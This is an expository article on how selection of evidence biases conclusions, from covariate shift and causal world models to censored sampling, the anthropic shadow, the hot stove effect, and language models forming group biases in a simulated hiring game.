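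One of their examples can be restated in terms of deliveries along a street. The learner's rules all have the form "on time up to a certain house number, late beyond it". Its records cover only odd-numbered houses, where every delivery was late, and the target population contains only even-numbered houses. The divergence between the two populations is small because odd and even numbers alternate along the street. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no house belongs to both populations, so no house can violate it. The deliveries to even-numbered houses could all be late or all be on time, and the learner would have the same data. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in these two situations add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

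Weighting can make predictions better or worse in situations that the learner cannot tell apart. For example, a learner might have records from a one-kilometre road where deliveries are on time along the first 700 metres, late for the next 200, and on time for the last 100. It must choose one cut-off point, predicting "on time" before it and "late" after it, and its predictions will be used only on the last 100 metres. Without weights, the best cut-off is at 700 metres, which is wrong about only 10% of the records, but those are the records from the last 100 metres. Weighting the records to match the target population moves the cut-off to the end of the road, so every prediction for the last 100 metres is correct.

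But suppose deliveries on the last 100 metres have since become late. The learner's records and list of target addresses are the same, yet the weighted rule is now wrong every time and the unweighted rule is right every time. This situation violates the covariate shift assumption, so it is unsurprising that weighting fails, but the learner cannot tell from its data which situation it is in.

These results do not undermine the 70% estimate, because there were only two kinds of job and the agent had many records of each. They matter when descriptions are so detailed that the agent rarely sees the same kind of case twice. Overlap alone does not solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their examples would be essentially unchanged if the missing cases had a very small chance of being observed. Ben-David and Urner later found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even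 under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be target cases without outcomes, which are often much cheaper to collect.

### Robust agents and causal models

Whether a relation still holds after a shift often depends on which variable causes the other. Suppose late deliveries lead to complaints, and the agent uses complaints to predict which jobs were late. If the company removes its complaints form, the agent will see no complaints and may conclude that every job was on time. A different mix of city and rural roads would not harm a prediction from job type in this way, because road type affects punctuality and not the other way round. Records of complaints and late jobs show that the two go together, but generally not which causes the other.

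Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that adapting to shifts therefore implicitly involves causal discovery. They prove that any agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can be used to predict which values tend to occur together and also the effect of an intervention, which is a change made to a variable from outside.

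The theorem measures performance by regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. It has several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and under all random mixtures of them. Setting every road to "flooded" is an example.
- It knows which intervention has taken place, but gets no chance to retrain.
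- Its decision affects its score directly, and not by changing something else in the environment. A forecaster fits this description, but a driver usually does not.
- Some shifts change which decision is best.

If the agent is optimal under every such shift, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score, except in rare, finely balanced environments. If it has some regret, its choices determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. When the regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts.

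The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give a small example whose numbers can also be applied to deliveries. Suppose 70% of deliveries are late when there is a flood warning and 10% are late when there is not. An agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a delivery will be late, and an observer wants to recover the two percentages from the agent's predictions.

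The observer tells the agent that there will be a flood warning with probability q, and that otherwise someone will make sure the job is on time. Jobs are late with probability 0.7 under a flood warning, so the overall probability of a late job is 0.7q. An optimal agent predicts "late" when this is above one half and "on time" when it is below, so it switches at q = 5/7. The observer can recover the 0.7 from the switching point by calculating 0.5 ÷ 5/7. A similar test without a flood warning gives 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude that flooding affects punctuality without ever having seen a delivery.

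The assumption that decisions have no effect on the environment excludes many ordinary agents. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, gives the example of a controller that is rewarded for using a sprinkler to keep a lawn moist. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment.

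Other work relaxes different assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that do well on average across a set of tests and may act partly at random. In one type of test, the agent bets on whether an action will produce a certain result more than k times in n attempts. Its bets across different values of k show roughly how likely it takes the result to be. If the agent can observe its surroundings fully, the approximate effects of its actions can be recovered from these bets. Counterfactuals, such as whether a particular late job would have been on time by another route, generally cannot. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies an agent that is not told which task or environment it is in, so any knowledge of the environment has to come from its memory of what has happened so far.

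According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that cares only about the immediate result can be optimal without learning a model of how its environment changes from one step to the next.

These theorems concern what an outside observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the original theorem does not show that the agent represents the causal model internally. It also does not show that an agent can learn such a model from its experience. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal relations undetermined, no agent can learn them from those data, and an agent that has not learned them will fail under some of the shifts. They also note that new selection biases do not fit naturally into their framework, because changing which cases an agent sees does not intervene on the world that produces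 them. An agent that satisfied the theorem could therefore still misjudge the region's on-time rate if it did not know how a dispatcher had chosen its jobs.

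## How should knowledge of how evidence was selected change the conclusion?

If an agent learns how a dispatcher chose its jobs, it may need to draw different conclusions from the same records. Bayesian inference shows how much those conclusions should change. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data arrive, and multiplies each probability by the likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The reasoner takes what it knows about the selection rule into account when calculating the likelihood.

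### Inference from censored evidence

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, treat selection as censoring, which lets some possible observations reach the learner and blocks others. Let S(d) be 1 if observation d can get through and 0 if it can't. The likelihood of an observation under hypothesis h is then:

P(d | h, S) = S(d) P(d | h) / Σ S(d′) P(d′ | h)

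The sum covers every possible observation d′, so the denominator is the probability under h that an observation is selected. This probability can differ between hypotheses, so the selection rule can change the conclusion. The paper's first equation omits the denominator and makes the probability of h proportional to S(d) P(d | h) P(h). S(d) equals 1 for whatever the learner actually saw, whichever hypothesis is true, so it cancels and the selection rule has no effect. Hayes and colleagues do express the idea in words, by describing each observation as a random draw from the uncensored cases.

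For example, suppose small birds are a quarter of all the animals on a large island, and explorers show us three small birds that all have a certain enzyme in their blood. There are two ways this could have come about:

- In property sampling, the explorers show only animals that tested positive for the enzyme.
- In category sampling, they catch only small birds and then test them.

Consider two hypotheses, "only small birds have the enzyme" and "all animals have it". Under both, the probability that a random animal is a small bird with the enzyme is 1/4. In property sampling, we get the likelihood of each bird by dividing this by the proportion of animals with the enzyme, which is 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The likelihood is therefore 1 under the first and 1/4 under the second, so three birds favour the first by 4³ = 64 to 1. In category sampling, we divide by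 the proportion of small birds instead, which is 1/4 under both hypotheses. Both likelihoods are then 1, so the data favour neither hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of three birds, property sampling | Likelihood of three birds, category sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All small birds have it, and no other animals | 1 | 1 |
| All animals have it | 1/64 | 1 |
| Half of small birds have it, and no other animals | 1 | 1/8 |

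The last row shows that property sampling also has a weakness. It gives evidence about which kinds of animal have the enzyme, but not about how many small birds lack it, because the sample excludes birds without it.

### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists often use the simpler distinction between strong and weak sampling, described in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012). In strong sampling, each example is a random draw from the cases that fit the true hypothesis, so if h covers |h| cases, each has a likelihood of 1/|h| under h. In weak sampling, examples arise without regard to the hypothesis, so the data can rule hypotheses out but do not favour any of those that remain.

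The "number game", which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, shows the difference between strong and weak sampling. A computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and people guess which other numbers it would produce. Suppose it produces 2, 16 and 4. If the program drew these at random from the numbers that fit the rule (strong sampling), they favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1, because the range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were powers of two. If the numbers were instead chosen without regard to the rule and then found to fit it (weak sampling), they favour neither rule, because all three fit both.

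Real evidence often lies somewhere between the two. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone who tries four Australian beers, all about 4.5% alcohol, and then meets a Belgian beer at 8.5%. The first four were not independent draws from the world's beers: two were the same brand, and similar bars tend to serve all of them. To allow for this, Navarro and colleagues suppose that each example has a probability w of being strongly sampled. Its likelihood, if it fits h, is:

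P(x | h) = (1 − w)/|X| + w/|h|

Here |X| is the number of possible examples, which is 100 in the number game.

| w | Odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" after 2, 16 and 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 132 to 1 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 364 to 1 |

In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalised as if they believed in some mixture, but the mixture varied a lot from person to person.

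The sampling assumption also affects how much variety in the evidence should matter. If dogs and whales share a property, people are more willing to extend it to all mammals than if dogs and cats share it. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* reports that this effect was weaker when people thought the examples were chosen at random. Someone choosing examples to illustrate a property of all mammals would probably not pick two household pets, but a random process might.

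### How people respond to selection rules

Many people take selection into account. In two experiments with 126 adults, Lawson and Kalish found that people extended a new property to few other animals after property sampling and to considerably more after category sampling. Hayes and colleagues found the same difference in four experiments where both groups saw identical samples. They also tested whether the difference grew and shrank as their model predicted.

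In the first experiment, 100 students saw 20 small birds from an unexplored island, all with an invented property called "plaxium blood". They then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, owls, mice and other animals would have it. Some students also saw five animals that lacked plaxium, including a crow and a frog. Seeing these animals greatly lowered the estimates after category sampling but had no clear effect after property sampling. This makes sense because the absence of other animals from a property sample had already suggested that they lacked plaxium.

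The second experiment varied the sample size. Its 225 participants were told that a robot was collecting rocks on another planet, and that it had either a claw too small for large rocks or a camera that detected plaxium. After two small rocks with plaxium, the two groups gave similar ratings for other rocks. After six, the camera group was clearly less willing than the claw group to expect plaxium in large rocks, and the evidence for a difference was even stronger after twelve. In the bird example, the odds from property sampling would likewise grow from 16:1 after two birds to 4,096:1 after six, while the odds from category sampling would stay even.

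The other two experiments varied how common large rocks were. If there are 25 small rocks for every large one, nine small rocks from the plaxium camera favour "only small rocks have plaxium" over "all rocks have plaxium" by only (26/25)⁹, or about 1.4 to 1. The selection rule should therefore matter less when large rocks are rare. Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect among 789 participants when the ratio was about six to one, and neither did three similar studies. The effect did appear among 423 participants when the ratio was about 25 to one and the instructions showed the two kinds of rock in side-by-side columns. People can apparently combine a selection rule with information about how common things are, but they may need to be shown that information clearly.

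After property sampling, people were also more confident than the model that other small birds, the kind of animal they had seen, would have plaxium. They seem to have overlooked the small birds that the screening test would have removed.

### People who ignore selection

People vary widely around these averages. Goswami and Hayes (2023), in *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning*, tested 170 people under both selection rules. Before training, 84 of them (49%) generalised at least as broadly after property sampling as after category sampling.

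In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found a similar split in a task with a precise right answer. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added others only if there were fewer than three of these. All participants knew this rule and had passed a test on it.

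Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the average is 70, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either made this correction in full or ignored the hidden numbers completely. Reminding participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced this neglect by about half. More people ignored the hidden numbers when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the correction was no harder. This suggests that many people could have made the correction but did not think of it.

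Goswami and Hayes tried to teach the correction with coloured balls, some of which contained prizes. In one version, balls of the other colours were stuck in the bag, so their absence was uninformative. In the other, the balls shown were ones already known to contain prizes, so the absence of other colours was informative. In a first experiment with 201 people, trained participants distinguished more sharply between the two selection rules than untrained ones. In the experiment with 170 people, training had no reliable effect overall, but the 84 who had initially ignored the rule did improve. Their improvement may not be due to the training, because Goswami and Hayes had picked them for their low first scores, which were probably partly due to chance, and had no untrained group for comparison.

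People can also correct a conclusion after learning that they were wrong about the selection rule. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) told participants that one robot had collected a sample, then later said that this was a mistake and a different robot had collected it. Participants based their final judgements on the corrected account. But they saw pictures of the whole sample again before judging, so the experiment does not show that they could have reinterpreted it from memory.

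Often nobody tells the learner how the evidence was selected. In *Censor Detection*, Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021) showed people a restaurant's online ratings and asked what a larger set would look like. People were more likely to add missing ratings if the sample had few ratings of some kind, such as one-star reviews, or if the distribution didn't have the shape they expected. To suspect censoring, they needed some prior idea of what uncensored ratings look like.

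### Tests on language models

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested five language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, on the number game and a similar game with cities in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. When asked a plain question, the models mostly showed no growing preference for the narrowest rule as examples accumulated. In the number game, Llama-3-8B's answer was "yes" for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people.

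GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's once the prompt listed the properties of each number, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. The model could already state these properties correctly when asked directly, so it apparently hadn't used them when the prompt left them out.

These models are now well behind the best ones. The study also did not vary the selection rule, since every prompt said that the program had produced the numbers. It tested whether models reason as if examples are strongly sampled, but not whether they would change their conclusions if told that someone had selected the examples differently.

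### When selection can be ignored

A learner doesn't always need to model how its data were selected. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can leave the selection process out:

- The data are "missing at random", which means that the probability of the observed pattern of gaps may depend on recorded values but not on the missing ones.
- The selection process is "distinct" from the quantity of interest, so that learning how the gaps arise would not in itself say anything about that quantity.

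To see why this works, let θ be the quantity of interest, ψ the unknown features of the selection process, and m the pattern of gaps. The probability of what the learner has is a sum over all possible missing values:

P(recorded, m | θ, ψ) = Σ P(recorded, missing | θ) × P(m | recorded, missing, ψ)

If the data are missing at random, the last factor is the same for all missing values and can move outside the sum:

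P(recorded, m | θ, ψ) = P(m | recorded, ψ) × P(recorded | θ)

The first factor no longer involves θ, so it cancels when the learner compares possible values of θ. Category sampling of the birds meets the condition if we know what proportion of animals are small birds. Property sampling does not meet it, because whether an animal appears depends on its blood.

The phrase "missing at random" can mislead, because the gaps may be highly systematic. Suppose that the delivery agent has a list of all jobs by type but knows the outcomes only of those it took:

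- If it turns down most rural jobs because they are rural, the condition holds, and the agent can ignore its own preference as long as it estimates city and rural jobs separately.
- If it turns down rural jobs because earlier ones in its records were late, the condition still holds. But for methods that statisticians judge by how they perform over repeated samples, Rubin also requires the data to be "observed at random", and this agent's data are not. (The next section explains the errors that can result.)
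- If a dispatcher assigns jobs using a forecast that the agent never sees, the condition fails, because the gaps depend on unrecorded road conditions that also affect the missing outcomes.
- If a dispatcher knows the true rural on-time rate and assigns fewer rural jobs the lower it is, the selection process is not distinct from that rate. The number of rural jobs is then evidence about the rate.

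When the conditions fail, the learner needs a model of how records went missing. Suppose half of 100 rural jobs are late, but a fault deletes 40% of the late ones from the log, leaving 50 on-time and 30 late jobs. The recorded on-time rate is 62.5%. An agent that knows the deletion rate can divide the 30 late jobs by 0.6 to get 50, and so recover the true on-time rate of 50%. An agent that knows neither the deletion rate nor the number of missing jobs can conclude only that the on-time rate is above zero and at most 62.5%, and even that assumes no on-time jobs were deleted.

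### Evidence that depends on survival

Sometimes the event of interest destroys the record. Suppose storms hit 20% of a drone fleet's flights, and only one drone in ten survives a storm. Out of 100 flights, 80 avoid storms and 2 survive one, so storms appear in only 2 of the 82 recovered logs, or 2.4%. An operator who has only these logs, but knows how deadly storms are, can work back to the true figure of 20%. (A later section covers AI agents that store only their successes.)

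*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies similar reasoning to the Earth and argues that we tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would probably have prevented our existence. We are unlikely to find such a catastrophe in our own history, however common it is elsewhere. The histories that nobody could have lived to observe are called the "anthropic shadow". The paper measures the resulting error with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". If we define this as the true probability divided by the probability estimated from survivors' records, it would be about 8 for the drones.

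*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) makes the related point that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, even if cosmic catastrophes are frequent. It therefore proposes using how late our civilisation arose as evidence instead. Suppose catastrophes destroyed half of the remaining habitable planets every billion years. Planets where civilisation takes three billion years longer to appear would then be only an eighth as likely to produce one, so most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. Ours arose relatively late, which is evidence against such a high rate.

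Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk the way survivorship bias would. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is "probably ok after all", though its writer thinks there is a high chance of having missed something.

Much of the disagreement can be put in terms of the denominator in the formula for censored evidence. Suppose that a planet's history has ten periods, and that one of them contains a catastrophe of a kind that only one planet in ten survives. Let p be the probability of such a catastrophe in each period. The probability that a given planet survives with exactly one catastrophe on record is:

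10 × 0.1p × (1 − p)⁹

This expression is largest when p is 10%, which is also what a simple count gives. The chance of surviving a catastrophe multiplies the whole expression by 0.1, so it does not affect which p fits best. If we treat histories without survivors as censored, however, we must divide by the probability of surviving all ten periods, (1 − 0.9p)¹⁰, and the best-fitting p rises to about 53%.

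The case for dividing is that nobody could have observed the other histories, just as nobody could have seen an animal without plaxium in a property sample. The case against is that our survival was not guaranteed and was more likely if the risk was low, so it is evidence of low risk, which dividing ignores. Commenting online on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, trammell supposes that a yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Surviving one year favours the lower risk by 0.9 to 0.5, and surviving ten years favours it by about 357 to 1. But if we condition on having survived, the odds stay even however many years pass.

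In the drone example, the operator is right to divide, because the operator exists whatever happens to the drones and receives logs only from those that return. An operator who followed one particular drone from take-off would learn something from its safe return. It is less clear which case ours resembles. If there are so many planets that some would have observers at any level of risk, the fact that someone survived is little evidence about the risk, and the question is whether each survivor should treat their own existence as further evidence. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, is one principle that supports doing so, but according to Trammell, Thomas's argument does not rely on it.

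Some evidence avoids this dispute because it would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. For example, the Moon's craters show how often large objects have struck near Earth, and those impacts did not harm life here.

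## Why do agents that avoid poor results form false beliefs?

An agent also selects its own evidence when it gives up on things that have gone badly. Suppose the delivery agent tries a shortcut twice, meets heavy traffic both times and stops using it. If the shortcut is usually quick, the agent won't find out. If the first two trips had been unusually fast, the agent would have kept taking the shortcut, and later trips would have corrected its estimate. Experience therefore tends to correct overestimates but leave underestimates in place. This asymmetry causes the hot stove effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March named in 2001 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

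An agent can underestimate an option without abandoning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that trying the option less often after poor results is enough to cause this bias. For example, a firm that has had a bad experience with graduates of one university may hire a few of them when it can't fill its posts from elsewhere, but it will still tend to underrate them.

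### Deriving the bias

Suppose the agent records how many minutes the shortcut saves on each trip. These savings are normally distributed with a true mean of zero and standard deviation σ. After k trips, the agent makes h more if its average saving so far is positive, and only l more if not. It then averages all the recorded savings.

Let x be the average of the first k trips and m the number of later ones. The later trips save nothing on average, so the expected final average, given x, is:

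E(final average | x) = kx / (k + m)

With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, an agent that saves an average of ten minutes on its first two trips makes ten more. Its expected final average is 20/12, or about 1.7 minutes. An agent that loses an average of ten minutes makes only one more trip, and its expected final average is −20/3, or about −6.7 minutes. The two starts are equally likely, but the bad one leaves an error four times as large.

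To get the overall bias, we average over all possible values of x. Its standard deviation is σ/√k, and its positive values contribute σ/√(2πk) to its mean. Its negative values contribute the same amount with a minus sign. Multiplying each contribution by the weight that the first trips have in the final average gives:

E(final average) = σ/√(2πk) × [k/(k + h) − k/(k + l)]

= −σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

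For k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with estimates below the true value. The bias is proportional to σ, so if trip times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the agent underestimates the shortcut's value by 1.4 minutes on average.

The agent has recorded every trip accurately and taken a simple average of the results. This average is unbiased when the number of trips is fixed in advance, but here the number depends on the early results, so bad early results count for more than good ones.

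Denrell also proves that the bias does not depend on the normal distribution or on having only two sample sizes. For any distribution of payoffs, it equals k times the covariance between x and 1/(k + m). If a better start always leads to more trips, 1/(k + m) falls as x rises, so the covariance and the bias are negative. The bias is also negative for a learner that gives more weight to recent results, provided its initial belief is correct. Such a learner forgets a bad start only as fast as new results come in.

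### When the bias reverses or fades

The size and direction of the bias depend on how many samples the agent takes after each kind of start. The table uses the formula above with k = 2 and σ = 1:

| Extra samples after a good start | Extra samples after a poor start | Average error | Share of learners below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.235 | 68% |
| 10 | 1 | −0.141 | 59% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
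| 1 | 10 | +0.141 | 41% |
| 100 | 10 | −0.041 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.005 | 52% |

An agent that gathers more evidence about options that start badly will overestimate its options on average. A food inspector who returns more often to restaurants that did poorly on their first inspection will correct most of the unlucky results but leave many of the lucky ones uncorrected.

The last two rows show the bias fading as samples accumulate. It fades only because learners who started badly also keep sampling. If they always take just one more sample, giving more samples to the others makes the average bias slightly larger, and it approaches −0.188. (The next section covers learners that stop exploring and stay wrong for ever.)

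The bias is also greatest when an option is about as good as the alternatives, so that its true average is close to the agent's cut-off. It is smaller for options that are obviously good or obviously bad. Suppose the agent continues to the larger sample only if the first two results average more than 1, while the true average is still zero. About 92% of learners then take the smaller sample, so sample size depends less on whether the first results were good or bad, and the bias shrinks from −0.141 to −0.052.

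### Bayesian learners

Taking a simple average ignores that three results are weaker evidence than twelve. A Bayesian learner allows for this by staying closer to its prior when it has little data. In Denrell's example, the true values of options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every learner knows this. Each learner studies one option, whose results vary around its true value with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the learner takes two samples and then either ten more or one more.

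The average belief across all learners must equal the average value of the options, which is zero, because a rational learner that expected further results to raise its estimate would raise it immediately. But 53.4% of learners end up believing that their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. That share rises to about 58% if individual results have a standard deviation of 5.

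These two results are compatible because learners who start well collect more data, so their beliefs can move further from the prior, while those who start badly remain less sure and stay closer to zero. In the first example, the favourable beliefs must be about 15% further from zero than the unfavourable ones for the average to be zero.

Denrell describes this as most Bayesian learners underestimating what they are learning about, but the comparison is with the average option, so most learners need not underrate the option they have. In this example, the true value of that option is equally likely to be above or below a learner's final estimate, whatever results the learner saw. This agrees with Rubin's condition, since the learner decided whether to take more samples using only the results it had recorded.

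The protection depends on having the right prior. A delivery agent that wrongly expects shortcuts to be slow will quickly correct this belief if the first ones it tries are fast. If they are slow, it will try few others and keep much of its original mistake.

### Comparing options

Agents usually have several options to compare. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the option it chose.

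For example, suppose a delivery agent has two routes, A and B, and each is on time half the time. It tries each once, then uses whichever did better for its third trip, tossing a coin if they did equally well. There are four equally likely ways for the first two trips to go:

| First two trips | Route for the third trip | Expected on-time record of A |
|---|---|---|
| A on time, B late | A | 75% |
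| A late, B on time | B | 0% |
| Both on time | Coin toss | 87.5% |
| Both late | Coin toss | 12.5% |

The last column averages 43.75%, and the same calculation gives the same result for B. So the agent's expected record for each route is more than six percentage points too low. If both routes were on time 90% of the time, the error would be 2.25 points.

The agent's overall record does not have this error, since on average it is on time for exactly half of its three trips. The bias appears only when it calculates a separate average for each route, which it must do to choose between them. Denrell's theorem covers a single option whose sample size rises with its own early results. In a bandit problem the sample size also depends on the results of the other options, but the mechanism is the same, because a route that starts badly is tried less often and its average has fewer chances to recover.

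### Stereotypes of groups that do not differ

Some psychologists think this kind of learning could produce social stereotypes. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated an agent that could ask for help from four groups of people. Members of every group had a 90% chance of helping. The agent used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the agent's current beliefs.

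At the start, the agent considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so its estimate for each group was 50%. One success raised its estimate for a group to 67%, and a second raised it to 75%, which made the agent more likely to choose that group again. In 50 simulations of 40 rounds each, the agent typically chose one group in most rounds and rated it above the others. Agents that chose at random formed more accurate impressions.

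This can happen without any bad experience. An agent that got help from one group 27 times out of 30 would estimate that group's success rate at 87.5%. If it approached another group only once and got help, its estimate for that group would be 67%. The estimate for each group started at 50%, far below the true rate, and only contact with that group could raise it. If success rates in the simulated world had been spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the agent's beliefs would have been right on average, as in Denrell's Bayesian example.

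Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with a total of 2,404 participants. In the first, people visited an imaginary city and chose business partners from four made-up groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. They made 40 choices and earned one cent for each partner who helped. Afterwards they estimated how often members of each group would help and rated how warm and competent each group was. Like the simulated agents, participants saw differences between the groups that did not exist.

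Real stereotypes are often more complicated than "good" or "bad". *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), a later study by the same three psychologists, asked 1,310 people to fill 20 jobs in the same city, including doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Participants could generalise from one job to similar ones, so someone who saw a Tufa fail as a doctor might also avoid hiring Tufas as vets. They came to see the groups as differing in both warmth and competence. To check that participants' own choices were responsible, the researchers had some of them watch the mayor make random hires instead. Further experiments found that making exploration less costly reduced the stereotypes.

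### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose whom to hire, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job.

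The researchers divided the jobs into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. They then measured how unevenly each group was spread across the types:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of H(group)

Here H is the entropy, in bits, of a group's hires across the four job types. H is 2 when the hires are evenly spread and 0 when they are all of one type, so stratification runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for a single type. The score would be 1 if every group had half its hires in one type and half in another. Random hiring scores slightly above zero because a group's hires, which number about ten, will rarely be spread perfectly evenly.

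| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The average of 1.39 is about what we would see if 85% of each group's hires were in one job type and 15% in another. Tech Brew's July 2026 coverage of the research described one way this happened. After a model learned that someone it had hired was not a good doctor, it avoided hiring that person's group as doctors and gave them jobs as janitors instead.

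The models do not seem to have been biased about the made-up groups at the start. The groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, and when a model filled only one vacancy in each run, its choices showed less stratification than random assignment over 40 rounds. When Wu and colleagues used real ethnic labels and jobs that people stereotypically associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified heavily but made similar assignments each time, which suggests that they were mostly repeating stereotypes from their training.

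These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations old, but newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors in every family Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias that uses single questions, tended to do worse in the hiring game. A test like BBQ cannot detect a bias that a model acquires only after it starts making decisions.

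### What reduced stratification

Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' settings, the task and the instructions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Usually a small reduction, often not statistically significant |
| More random choice of words (higher "temperature") | A significant reduction in only one of four models |
| Lowering the success rate from 90% to 10% | Less stratification, but only two combinations of model and prompt scored below random assignment |
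| Giving applicants' age and education | An average reduction of 0.70 |
| Giving applicants' hair colour and tattoo shape | An average reduction of 0.42 |
| Telling the model to be fair, or that the city values diversity | Some reduction, but not reliably |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Scores below random assignment for nearly all models |

The tests with extra information about applicants used a different task, in which models chose refugees for places in Canadian cities. Stratification was also high in the basic version of that task, averaging 1.13, so the effect does not depend on the hiring scenario.

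The bonus for variety worked best. For each hire, the model received an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n was the number of times it had already hired someone from that group for that type of job. The bonus was 1 point for the first such hire, half a point for the second, and so on. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased even with this bonus.

The bonus made exploration worthwhile, but it also rewarded evenness for its own sake. A model could receive it while still believing one group made better doctors, so a low score does not show that the model's beliefs had improved. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires when groups really were suited to different jobs, so someone who doesn't know whether groups differ can't be sure in advance that it will help.

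### Does repeating a choice show a false belief?

The stratification score in the hiring game measures only choices, not beliefs. A model that believed all the groups were equally good could still hire a Tufa for every medical job out of convenience, and it would get the same score as a model that thought Tufas were better doctors. A sceptic might also say that the models did nothing wrong. If Tufas have succeeded as doctors nine times out of ten, there is little to gain from trying anyone else, and in this game there was nothing to gain, because the groups were equally good.

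The test with a 10% success rate partly supports this objection. When repeating a choice usually failed, models spread their hires more evenly, but most still stratified more than random assignment would. GPT-4o was the fairest model in that test, but its stratification rose back to 0.82 when it answered directly and success rates varied realistically between jobs, from 6% to 87%.

To study beliefs more directly, Wu and colleagues ran a version in which the groups did differ. For each job type, one group had a 90% chance of success and the others had 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at each type of job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

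This is weak evidence of false beliefs. The models had to name a group, so one that had noticed no differences would have had to guess and would have scored about the same. The task was also hard, because a model that divided its hires evenly would have tried each group only two or three times at each type of job. Choosing the group with the best record would then have been right only about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, this would rise to about 39%, but the models still scored only 26.2%. They learned less than they could have, but the test doesn't show that they confidently believed something false.

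The evidence about people is better because Bai and colleagues asked participants to estimate each group's success rate. Asking models for the same estimates after a game with equal groups would test the objection more directly.

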